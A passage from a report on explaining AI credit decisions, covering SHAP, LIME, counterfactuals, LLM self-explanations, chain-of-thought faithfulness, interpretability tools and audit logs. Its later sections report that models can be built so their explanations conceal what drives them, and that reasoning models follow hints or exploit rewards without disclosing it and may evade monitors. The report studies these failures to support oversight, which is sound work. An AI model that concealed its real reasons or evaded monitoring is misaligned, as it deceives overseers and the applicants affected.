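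Counterfactuals are still useful for finding errors in the data, which Wachter and colleagues count among their main purposes. If the letter says the lender refused the loan "because your income was €0", an applicant with a salary will notice the mistake.

### From one applicant to the whole model

So far these are all local explanations. A validator who wants a global one can calculate SHAP values for many people and average their sizes. Suppose the lender has 100 applicants, and compares each with the 10-point reference:

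| Type of applicant | Number | Points for income | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal income, low debt | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Low income only | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| High debt only | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| Both | 5 | 25 | 35 |
| Average | | 5.25 | 4.75 |

Income matters slightly more across all applicants because low income is common in this group. But debt matters more for our applicant, who is one of the five with both problems. If a lender used the global ranking to choose the reasons in its letters, it would tell her that income was the main factor, which contradicts its own SHAP values for her.

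Averages also hide the interaction between debt and income, which is the most important thing about this model. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest giving a reviewer a different kind of overview, a small set of individual explanations that the software chooses to cover the important features without much repetition. These take longer to read than a ranking, but a reviewer might notice that debt counts for far more when income is low.

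### Which methods firms use

In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI also used some explainability method. Feature importance, a general ranking of the inputs, was the most common at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more methods. The Bank didn't report separate figures for LIME or counterfactuals, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that banks surveyed for a 2023 European Banking Authority report listed counterfactuals among their methods.

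These figures count firms rather than decisions, so a bank that tried SHAP on one fraud model counts the same as one that uses it for every loan refusal. The figures also don't show how many firms pass the results on to customers, since developers use these methods too, to find faults in their own models.

Supervisors may encourage wider use of explanation tools. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the IAIS suggests that insurers might be allowed to use complex models if they also use tools such as Shapley values or LIME and recognise the tools' limits. A firm with several methods should decide in advance which method and reference it will use to produce the reasons in its letters. Otherwise an employee could run every method on a disputed refusal and pick the answer that is easiest to defend.

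## How reliable are post-hoc explanations?

Post-hoc explanations can reveal faults in a model, but they are weak evidence of why it refused a particular person. Most of the experiments that support this conclusion date from 2018 to 2022. Later work has mostly confirmed their findings and tried to establish when people can trust an explanation. In 2025, Pérez-Cruz and colleagues listed the problems for financial supervisors. An explanation may misrepresent the model, change drastically after a small change in the data, fail to hold for a wider population, or look plausible but mislead people. There is also no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct.

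### Is the explanation true to the model?

Researchers can test faithfulness properly only when they already know what the explanation should say. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of test. In the first, researchers compare the explanation with the true importance of each feature, which requires a model they understand. In the second, called "remove and retrain", they delete the features that the explanation ranks highest, retrain the model and measure how far its accuracy falls. Neither helps much with our lender's refusal, because nobody knows the true importance of each feature in its neural network, and a retrained network is a different model from the one that refused the applicant.

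The arithmetic isn't a check either, because SHAP values add up correctly whichever reference the lender picks.

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) shows that a plausible list of features is weak evidence that a model works. The researchers trained a model on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same type of model on randomly assigned labels, so it had nothing to learn. In the cases they show, the two models' SHAP explanations are hard to tell apart. The explanations may describe both models correctly, but a director who saw only those for the second model would have no reason to suspect that it was useless.

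### Small changes, different reasons

Some instability comes from chance, because LIME picks its altered copies at random and two runs on the same refusal can give different answers. Using more samples is a fairly easy fix. In their experiments, Krishna and colleagues either increased the number until the explanations stopped changing much or used far more than earlier work recommended.

Sensitivity to the input is harder to fix. Two applicants with almost identical data and the same score may receive different reasons, however many samples the lender uses. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, which found that methods that probe a model with altered inputs were more prone to this than methods based on gradients, which measure how steeply the score changes as each feature changes slightly. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, argues that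 no better method could solve the problem, because it follows from approximating a complicated function with a simple one. That seems too strong, because if a model's score changes smoothly, its gradients at two neighbouring points are similar. And sometimes the explanation should change, because the model treats people differently on either side of a threshold.

The lender can test how stable the explanation is for its own model. It could make 100 copies of the applicant's data, change her income by up to 1% in each, keep the copies with nearly the same score and count how often the main reason stays the same. If debt is the main reason in 95 of them, the lender can name debt with some confidence. If debt is the main reason in half the copies and time in the job in the other half, the letter should mention both.

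### When methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies who used explanation tools at work. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One described a loan refusal in which one method showed a past bankruptcy counting towards the refusal and another showed it counting against.

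Nearly all of them thought it pointless to compare the raw numbers from different methods, so the researchers measured agreement by rank. Suppose SHAP lists our applicant's main problems as debt, income and time in the job, while LIME lists income, debt and time in the job. Both methods name the same three features, so the *feature agreement* is 100%. The *rank agreement* is only 33%, because time in the job is the only feature with the same position in both lists.

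The researchers then compared six methods on models trained with four datasets. One model was a neural network that classified criminal defendants as high or low risk from seven features. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in broadly opposite orders for several defendants. Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with 20 features. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. On news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position.

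These figures probably overstate the problem for lenders, because four of the six methods rely on gradients, which don't work for the tree-based models common in finance. Disagreement also doesn't prove that any method is wrong, since SHAP and LIME measure different things. But people still have to decide which explanation to use. In a second study, the researchers showed pairs of explanations to about 25 people from universities and companies. In 86% of responses, participants either chose by an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

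### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), contains the best-known proof against SHAP. The proof applies to any method that is both *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if the features' shares add up to the gap between the applicant's score and the reference group's average score. It is linear if, when features don't interact, each gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which is often used on neural networks.

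The difficulty is visible even with one feature. Suppose a reference group contains equal numbers of people at four levels of debt, and our applicant owes €10,000. Here are the risk points under three possible models, where more points are worse:

| Debt | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| €9,000 | 45 | 55 | 50 |
| €10,000 (applicant) | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| €11,000 | 55 | 45 | 50 |

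The average is 40 under every model, so SHAP always attributes 50 − 40 = 10 points to debt. But if the applicant pays off €1,000, her score improves under model A, gets worse under model B and stays the same under model C. She can't tell from the 10 points which model scored her.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that such models exist for any applicant, feature and reference group, provided that the type of model is flexible enough and the reference group includes people unlike her. Neural networks of reasonable size are flexible enough, but linear models are not. Suppose a user has to decide from the SHAP values whether a model behaves in one way or another near the applicant. *Sensitivity* is the chance of recognising the second behaviour and *specificity* the chance of recognising the first, each for the hardest model in its class. The theorem is

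*sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1*

and someone who ignored the explanation and tossed a coin would also reach 1.

This is a worst case, and explanation methods might do better on real models. The researchers therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications, and tested 20 cases per network. They used each method's explanations to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tables of data, but no method did well on images.

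The test is a little unfair to SHAP, which compares an applicant with a reference group and was not designed to predict the effect of small changes. But an applicant who reads that debt added 35 points will assume that owing less would help. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) later reported that a single group of correlated features is enough to make ordinary feature attribution fail, even for very simple functions, while methods that give one share to the whole group can succeed. A lender could therefore report "income and employment" as one reason, though this might be too vague for laws that require specific reasons.

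For a question about changes, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend rerunning the model. If a model is sensitive to a feature, the chance of discovering this in *n* random tries is at least

*1 − (1 − 2ε / Lδ)ⁿ*

where *ε* is the smallest change in the score that matters, *δ* is how far the user moves the feature, and *L* is a known limit on how fast the score can change. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tries give a 92% chance. For ten features that change together, the researchers put the number at roughly 20,000 tries for a chance above 90%, which is still trivial for a lender that can run its model a million times a second. The weak point is *L*. A decision tree's score can jump suddenly, so no such limit exists, and random tries may miss the jump.

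### Equally accurate models, different reasons

An explanation can be faithful and still depend on a more or less arbitrary choice of model. Bordt and colleagues trained a linear regression and a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote) on a diabetes dataset. The two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but for one patient who received the same prediction from both, the SHAP explanations differed.

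Counterfactuals vary in the same way. The researchers used a model built from decision trees to generate several for a typical person in the German loan data, then tried them on a logistic regression that had reached the same decision. Fewer than half changed the second model's decision. The lender could therefore retrain its model, refuse our applicant again and give a different reason, even though her finances hadn't changed. Both letters could be accurate, but she could reasonably doubt that either reason mattered much.

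Developers can also exploit this freedom deliberately. In 2020 Slack and colleagues showed that someone could build a model so that LIME and SHAP would not reveal what it relied on. Broadly, this works because both methods test the model on artificial combinations of features, so a developer can change how the model behaves on those combinations, and therefore the explanation, without changing decisions about real people. Günther and colleagues cite two results from 2024 showing that developers can build models that always come with harmless-looking explanations, and that such explanations are hard to audit afterwards.

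### When the lender and the applicant want different things

Bordt and colleagues argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable when the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. For example, a lender writing to someone who may sue it wants an explanation that is hard to contest, whereas a developer looking for faults in her own model wants the most revealing one.

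Their argument depends on complex models having no single true reason for a decision. An examiner therefore can't check the lender's letter against one, and the lender can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference group and even the model. Every choice may be defensible. On the German loan data, the researchers found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. An outside examiner could check that an explanation matches the model only by running the model, and then she would do better to test its decisions directly.

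Our lender has refused a 26-year-old with a short credit history and high debt. In this simplified example, a short history always adds 30 risk points and high debt always adds 20. SHAP multiplies each penalty by the share of the reference group that doesn't have the problem.

| Reference group | Have a short history | Have high debt | Points for history | Points for debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All borrowers | 20% | 50% | 24 | 10 |
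| Borrowers under 30 | 90% | 50% | 3 | 10 |

If the lender compares her with all borrowers, the main reason is her short credit history, which is closely tied to her age, and she might well ask whether the model discriminates against young people. If the lender compares her with other people under 30, the main reason is debt, and she probably won't ask. A lender that knows its model rejects too many good borrowers under 30 has a motive to choose the second comparison, and can do so without writing anything false.

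The argument works for this applicant, at least where she wants to challenge the model itself, but it works less well for other complaints. If the lender's data wrongly shows her income as zero, both sides usually gain from finding the mistake, because a lender makes no money by refusing good customers. Counterfactuals also give the lender less freedom than Bordt and colleagues suggest, because an auditor can check whichever one it sends. Leonelli objects that anyone who contests a LIME or SHAP explanation is contesting only an approximation of the model. This doesn't apply to a counterfactual that the lender has checked by rerunning the model.

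Regulators and auditors have good reason to ignore explanations and test decisions instead. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) did this in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, which audited decisions on about 80,000 personal loans from a large US online lending platform. But a refused applicant can't run the model or see the other loans, and the letter explaining the refusal may be all she has. This is a reason to keep the letter and restrict the lender's choices about how to explain the decision.

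### Honest explanations can be uninformative too

Günther and colleagues, who include two of the researchers behind the 2022 argument, no longer treat bad faith as the root of the problem. Their paper first appeared in August 2025, and they revised it in November 2026. They call an explanation *informative* if it lets the recipient rule out more ways the model might treat other people than she could from the decision alone. This is a modest requirement, but they prove that gradients, SHAP and ordinary counterfactuals all fail it when the model can be arbitrarily complex, even if the lender is honest and calculates everything exactly.

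Collecting more explanations doesn't help. If a hundred refused applicants pooled the letters explaining their refusals, they couldn't rule out any pattern of decisions about a finite group of other people. SHAP fails even for some models in which features never interact, where it should work best, if each feature's effect can be arbitrarily jagged.

The standard is demanding in that it considers only what recipients can rule out with certainty. A hundred letters that all cite debt might still make it very likely that debt matters, but the researchers leave probabilistic arguments like this to future work. The explanations would be informative if recipients knew that the model was a single shallow decision tree. A lender can't rely on this exception just because its model consists of shallow trees, since hundreds of them added together can behave like a very deep one.

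### Scoring methods against the AI Act

Sovrano and colleagues rated ten explanation methods to find out which best suit the AI Act. The ratings cover seven properties in three groups: faithfulness, robustness (whether explanations are stable and hard to manipulate) and complexity (whether they are short or detailed enough for the audience). A legal expert on the team decided which properties each article of the Act requires. Mandatory properties have a weight of 1, preferable ones 0.75 and partly required ones 0.5. The researchers also excluded methods of the wrong type, such as those that explain only single decisions when an article requires documentation of the whole model.

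SHAP ranked first overall for every provision they examined. For Article 86, which gives an affected person the right to an explanation, it scored 0.80 out of 1. Anchors, which looks for a short if-then rule that covers the decision, was second with 0.68, and RuleSHAP, which combines SHAP with rules, was third with 0.67.

These ratings do not prove that SHAP is the safe choice for a board. ChatGPT drafted them, and the researchers revised them all after reading the literature. They gave SHAP 5 out of 5 both for naming only features that matter and for missing none, although some versions of SHAP can assign importance to a feature the model does not use. They also gave it 4 for resisting manipulation, despite the 2020 result.

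The ranking depends heavily on these judgements. If the two ratings of 5 fell to 3, SHAP's total for Article 86 would drop to 0.67 and Anchors would come first. The researchers raised and lowered the legal weights by up to 0.2 and found that the rankings held, but they did not run the same test on the ratings. The study is more useful as a checklist than as a ranking, because it prompts a company to consider which properties an explanation needs before it picks a tool.

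### What the tools are good for

Defenders of post-hoc explanations can concede much of this. Bordt et al. and Günther et al. both accept that the methods help developers find errors. If an explanation suggests that a credit model relies on an applicant's reference number, a developer can check by changing the number and running the model again, and a false lead does little harm.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023), some of whose authors worked at the AI monitoring company Arthur, treats explanations as one signal to use alongside other testing and validation. The researchers propose letting developers control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. A lender could then choose a model whose explanations are more consistent. Consistency is useful, particularly for applicants who compare letters, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. Cross-checking is more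 useful when the methods disagree, because the lender then knows not to rely on a single list of reasons.

The most relevant tests for lenders come from FinRegLab, a US non-profit research organisation, which worked with Laura Blattner and Jann Spiess of Stanford on *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2023). The team applied tools from seven companies and open-source tools, including SHAP, to a range of credit models. It checked whether different tools gave consistent answers to the same questions about the same model. A shorter paper from the project, with the same title, lists the other criteria as fidelity to the model and usability. Usability included whether a tool could help a lender find a less discriminatory model.

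The summary in FinRegLab's *Explainability and Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) expresses "cautious optimism" that such techniques can help lenders manage their models. This is compatible with the case against using them in disputes, because a lender managing its own model has a strong incentive to look for the most revealing answer. The team also built the credit models for the study, so the results are better evidence of what the techniques can do when used carefully than of what refused applicants receive.

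## Can a large language model explain its own output?

An LLM will give a reason for anything it has written, and the reason usually sounds convincing. Experiments show that these reasons are informative on average but sometimes leave out what determined the answer, and a reader can't tell from the text when this has happened. Researchers can also examine the network's internal workings, but their methods are incomplete, and a company that accesses its model through a provider's interface can't use them.

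Suppose our lender has an LLM read applicants' bank statements and classify each person's income as stable or irregular. The credit model then uses the classification as a feature. The LLM classifies a freelance translator's income as irregular, the lender rejects her loan application, and she asks why.

### Why feature attribution fits text poorly

SHAP needs a list of features, and a bank statement doesn't come with one. The lender could treat words, lines or payments as features, and each choice would produce a different explanation. If it chose payments and the translator's statement had 200 of them, testing them in a thousand random orders would take about 200,000 runs of the LLM. At one cent a run, explaining a single classification would cost about €2,000. *From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), gives the amount of computation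 required as one reason such methods don't scale to the largest models.

Removing a payment from the statement is also awkward, because the balances no longer add up. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that unnatural text can make an LLM refuse a task, and that deleting a comma can change its answer. But sometimes an LLM still predicts the sentiment of a text after researchers have removed every word that expressed it, and an attribution method would then suggest that those words didn't matter.

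SHAP also needs a single number to divide among the inputs. For a one-word label such as "irregular", this can be the probability of that word. A 200-word refusal letter has no such number, because each word has its own probability, which depends on the words before it. SHAP would therefore give 200 lists of influences without explaining why the LLM produced that message.

Finally, a model can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the lender deletes one late payment from a statement to see whether it mattered. The model labels the original statement "irregular" in 14 of 20 runs and the altered one in 12 of 20. That difference could easily be random. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop from 70% to 60%, the lender would need about 350 runs of each version.

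In 2024, Singapore's monetary authority observed a general lack of established methods for explaining what generative AI produces, as Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note.

### Asking the LLM for its reasons

The lender could ask the LLM to explain its output. The LLM might reply that the translator's income arrives on different dates and from several payers, and an employee would probably accept this explanation.

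Herrewijnen and colleagues call LLMs' explanations of their own output "highly plausible, questionably faithful". An LLM generates the explanation the same way as the answer, by predicting likely words, and has no separate record of how it reached the answer. Asking for a reason can also change the answer. And because LLMs tend to agree with their users, the reason may match what the employee asking already suspected. People often find these explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

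In early tests, *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) examined several kinds of explanation that LLMs gave for their own answers, including counterfactuals and feature attributions. The explanations' faithfulness depended so heavily on the model and the task that the researchers concluded they "cannot generally be trusted".

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, are more optimistic. They argue that a faithful explanation of one answer should help someone predict the model's answers to similar questions. In their test, a model answers a question with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. The researchers then choose a similar patient from the same dataset. A second LLM predicts what the first will answer for the new patient, once without seeing the explanation and once with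 it. The measure is

*gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)*

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy improves by 9 of a possible 30 percentage points, or 30% of the possible improvement.

Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations from a different model that had given the same answer helped less, even when that model was stronger. A model's stated reasons therefore seem to contain some information that an outsider couldn't guess, which is evidence against the view that LLMs have no access to what drives their answers.

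But some explanations were badly misleading. Mayne and colleagues had five LLMs predict other answers by a model after reading its explanation. For leading models, all five predictors were wrong in about 7% of cases. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve.

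The lender can therefore use the LLM's stated reasons as leads. If irregular payment dates often appear among those reasons, the lender should test how the LLM treats freelancers. But the stated reasons aren't enough for the letter to the translator, because a plausible reason isn't evidence that the lender considered that factor. This matters especially in the United States, where the letter must describe the factors the lender actually considered.

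### What the chain of thought leaves out

Many LLMs now write out their reasoning before they answer. This chain of thought looks like better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a reason given afterwards, because text that comes before the answer can influence it. It may still be an incomplete explanation, because other things may have influenced the answer too.

Researchers usually test this by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the model follows the hint, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

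*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) traces the use of hints to test models' reasoning to a 2023 study by Turpin and colleagues, which found that suggestions from a supposed expert swayed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025, a study from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, tested two models trained to reason at length with six kinds of hint. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not a sign that an explanation is complete. When training had taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

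Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. When a hint influenced the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Small differences between models mean little, because three automatic scoring methods applied to the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

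The lowest rate, 35.5%, was for hints that referred to an earlier answer. If our lender gives the LLM a colleague's previous assessment of the translator along with her bank statements, the LLM might follow that assessment but explain its answer with several paragraphs about payment dates. The simplest precaution is to leave earlier assessments out of the input.

A customer who sees only the final answer learns even less. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the reasoning and the visible answers separately for words connected with the hint, in 10,506 cases where a model had chosen the wrong answer that the hint suggested:

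| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentions it | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone reading only the answers would have seen no sign of the hint in about two-thirds of these cases. None of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it. These figures are rough, because a keyword search misses paraphrases and can count a passing remark as an acknowledgment, and a model might have made some of these mistakes without any hint. But the difference between the two texts is far too large for these problems to explain.

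Failing to mention a hint that influenced the answer is only one way a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three kinds of unfaithfulness. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing, even though the words don't reflect that computation. Or its choice of words may encode information in a way a human reader wouldn't notice. Each kind needs a different test. Hints can expose a justification written after the fact. Researchers test whether the written steps matter by altering them and checking whether the answer changes. To look for hidden codes, they paraphrase the reasoning and check whether the model gets worse at the task.

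### Useful for monitoring, but not a full account

A chain of thought can help someone catch problems even if it isn't faithful. Suppose an auditor reads the LLM's reasoning for 1,000 applicants. In 12 cases, the LLM infers the person's nationality from transfers abroad and treats this as a sign of unstable income. The auditor has found a serious problem, and can confirm it by removing the transfers and running the LLM again. But the auditor can't conclude from the other 988 texts that nationality played no part in those classifications.

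*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that neither property is evidence of the other. It calls a behaviour monitorable if a monitor (a person or another LLM) detects the behaviour more accurately than a simple baseline does, in cases new to the monitor.

In one experiment, models wrote analyses of possible security flaws in computer code. When the researchers altered one model's internal activity associated with identifying a flaw, its verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 for random alterations of the same kind. This is modest evidence that the written step was connected to the computation behind the answer. Three LLM judges then marked the analyses, given the code, the reasoning and the correct answer. Their marks for this model were exactly right 42% of the time, while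 always answering "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three models, the judges marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

In the other experiment, a monitor could tell when a hint from an authority had changed a model's answer. But a rule that used only the final answer did just as well, so the result didn't show that the reasoning had helped. Li and colleagues studied fairly small models and few cases. Still, a lender that has a second LLM check the first one's explanations should test the checker on explanations the lender knows are wrong.

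Chains of thought may also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that, at most lengths, Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. This was mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains of thought that often left out the evidence a monitor needed, and sometimes wrote almost nothing. On one set of health questions, even its longer reasoning gave "an independent-looking rationale" for answers that a change to the prompt had influenced. But Astra's final answers to those questions mentioned the influence more often than Sol's did. The pattern in Young's table therefore doesn't hold for every model, and a company should test the one it uses.

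A company can't yet look up full test results on whether a model's explanations faithfully reflect how it produced its output. Davies and Bearman reviewed disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind up to mid-October 2026 and found that none reported a comprehensive set of these faithfulness tests.

### Looking inside the network

Researchers can avoid relying on the model's own account by studying its activations, the numbers that the network calculates as it processes text. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed a method at Anthropic for following the steps that lead to a single word of output:

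1. They train a substitute for the parts of the network that are hardest to read. It consists of millions of units, of which only about a hundred are active at each word. Many respond to something a person can recognise, such as a particular word or topic.
2. They put the substitute into the model and check the output. On a small 18-layer model, the best substitute chose the same next word for 50% of a varied set of test prompts, from which they had removed the easiest.
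3. For the prompt they want to explain, they add corrections so that the output matches the original model's exactly. They also freeze the model's attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words it draws on.
4. They calculate how much each active unit contributes to later ones, by multiplying its activity by the strength of the connection. For this one prompt the contributions add up, like the points on a scorecard.
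5. They remove the least important units. This typically cuts the number tenfold while losing about 20% of the behaviour explained.
6. They test the result by changing a unit's activity in the original model and checking whether the output changes as predicted.

In one example, the model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed three main paths to the output, running from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" through units that promote each word's first letter. This account is more specific than any list of influential words.

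It is also incomplete. The word "National" seemed to have almost no effect, probably because it works through attention, which the method doesn't explain. The corrections in the third step guarantee the same output but not the same mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues' tests generally agreed with the graphs, with some deviations. Even after trimming, a graph often has hundreds of units and tens of thousands of connections, and it explains only one word. A specialist might find something useful in a graph of the translator's one-word classification, but a full letter would need a graph for every word.

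Newer tools translate a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, into written descriptions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two modified copies of a model together. The first turns an activation into a written description, and the second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the first copy when the reconstruction is accurate, so its descriptions have to include information that the second can use. After training, the reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

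The researchers, also at Anthropic, used the tool to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version sometimes answered English questions in other languages. In one conversation, the descriptions suggested that the model was representing the user as a native Russian speaker long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers. The descriptions gave them a hypothesis they could check against the data.

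Descriptions can also be false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions sometimes named details that weren't in the input, such as a particular king when the text mentioned only a dynasty. The general theme was usually right, and claims that recurred across neighbouring words were more likely to be true. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses another common objection, that such a tool may reword the text the model is reading without using the activation.

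Two tools can also describe the same activation differently. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares this method with activation oracles, which are LLMs trained to answer questions about another model's activations. When an oracle was asked for a general description, fewer than half of the concepts in its answers also appeared in the autoencoder's. Both descriptions could be partly right, as SHAP and LIME explanations can be, but a lender couldn't send the translator either description as the reason it refused her.

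The tool built by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues can invent details, so they often read its descriptions for themes and repeated points, and they checked the conclusions of each case study with independent methods. They consider the tool especially well suited to audits, where it can suggest hypotheses and reveal safety problems that a model doesn't put into words.

### What a company can see through a provider's interface

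Most of this evidence is out of reach for a lender that sends text to a provider and gets text back.

| Evidence | Model reached through a provider's interface | Open-weight model the lender runs itself |
|---|---|---|
| Answer and stated reason | Yes | Yes |
| Chain of thought | In full, as a summary or not at all, depending on the provider | Yes, in full |
| Internal activity | No | Yes, with specialist staff |

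Providers have reasons to withhold a model's full reasoning. Davies and Bearman note that competitors could train their own models on it, and that it may contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They therefore recommend access for qualified outsiders such as evaluators, governments and accredited researchers, but don't list ordinary business customers.

A summary is a weak substitute for the full reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that it can remove hesitation, backtracking and corrections, making the reasoning look more coherent than it was. An employee who reads a summary of the translator's case might never learn that the model had changed its conclusion twice.

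The lender could switch to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the parameters. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes free software for using the method on popular open-weight models, but the lender would need people who could read the results. Adapting the model to bank statements adds another difficulty, because each tool that translates activations is trained for one specific model. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* notes that training a new tool for each adapted copy would cost more than the audit.

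### What the lender can offer instead

Even through an interface, the lender can check what the LLM wrote and measure how it behaves.

The lender can require the LLM to cite its sources. If the output reads "no income in March, page 4", an employee can look at page 4, and ordinary software can check that any quoted line appears there. The translator can check it too, and might point out that a client paid her in cash that month. A correct citation shows that the cited page supports the claim, but not that the LLM classified her income as irregular for that reason. The lender should therefore present the citation as support for the classification, not as its cause.

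Many systems search a company's files for relevant passages and add them to the LLM's input. A record of those passages provides a different kind of evidence about the output. Suppose the lender's system retrieves three passages from its lending manual for each case and records which ones. If the passage on self-employed applicants wasn't among the three in the translator's case, the lender has found a likely cause of the error without asking the LLM. If the passage was included, the lender knows only that the LLM could have used it.

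Tests can show what influences the LLM in general. The lender could take 300 past statements, change only the applicant's name and compare the classifications. If none changed, it could say with 95% confidence that the name alters the result for less than about 1% of similar applicants. If some did, it would also have to rerun the unchanged statements to see how many classifications change by chance.

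The lender can also run the hint experiment through an interface. It can add a note to each statement saying that a colleague considers the income irregular, then count how many more applicants the LLM classifies as having irregular income. The increase measures the note's influence directly, whether or not the LLM's reasoning mentions the note. The lender can also use Mayne and colleagues' test through the interface, by asking employees to predict the LLM's next classification with and without its stated reasons. If the reasons don't improve their predictions, there is little point in storing them as explanations.

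These tests describe groups of applicants and apply only to the version tested, so the lender has to repeat them when the provider changes the model. When a credit model refuses an applicant, the lender can explain the refusal more safely by taking the reasons from a method it has tested on that model and using the LLM only to put them into plain language. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest a similar role for LLMs, but warn that LLMs can omit reasons, overinterpret them or invent causes. They recommend a fixed output format and a verification step. For example, software could compare the reasons in each letter with the approved list before the lender sends it.

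Where no method gives a good enough explanation, supervisors may accept other controls. According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, the International Association of Insurance Supervisors suggests that insurers consider and document measures such as human oversight and tighter data management. In the translator's case, an employee could read the statements before anyone relied on the label "irregular", and write down why they agreed or disagreed with it. The employee could then answer the translator's questions about their own judgement, although the lender still couldn't tell her why the LLM had chosen the label.

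## What can an auditable log prove?

An auditable log can prove which version of a system ran, what data it received, what it did in what order, and who approved the result. It can't prove why a model produced its output, so it wouldn't help the employee who has to explain to the translator why the LLM classified her income as irregular. It also can't prove anything about events that nobody recorded.

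### What to record

Suppose the applicant whose income reached the credit model as zero complains about the refusal, and the lender uses an agent to handle complaints. For each of the agent's steps, a useful log entry would contain:

- the time;
- the versions of the model and of the prompt (the lender's standing instructions to it);
- the input, or a fingerprint of it;
- any documents the agent retrieved;
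- the output;
- any tool call, such as a database query or an instruction to send a letter, with its result;
- what the agent had permission to do;
- anyone who approved or overrode the step.

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code that software calculates from a text of any length. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change to the text gives a different one. The lender can log the hash of a 40-page bank statement and show later that its stored copy matches the original.

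*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a log format with eight fields for each action. The format records the agent's proposed action separately from the command that ran, because a faulty tool can turn the proposed action into a different command. When one agent hands work to another, the log also records which agent made the request and what authority it passed on. The paper recommends that each approval carry a digital signature tied to the specific action, which is harder to fake than a name in a text field.

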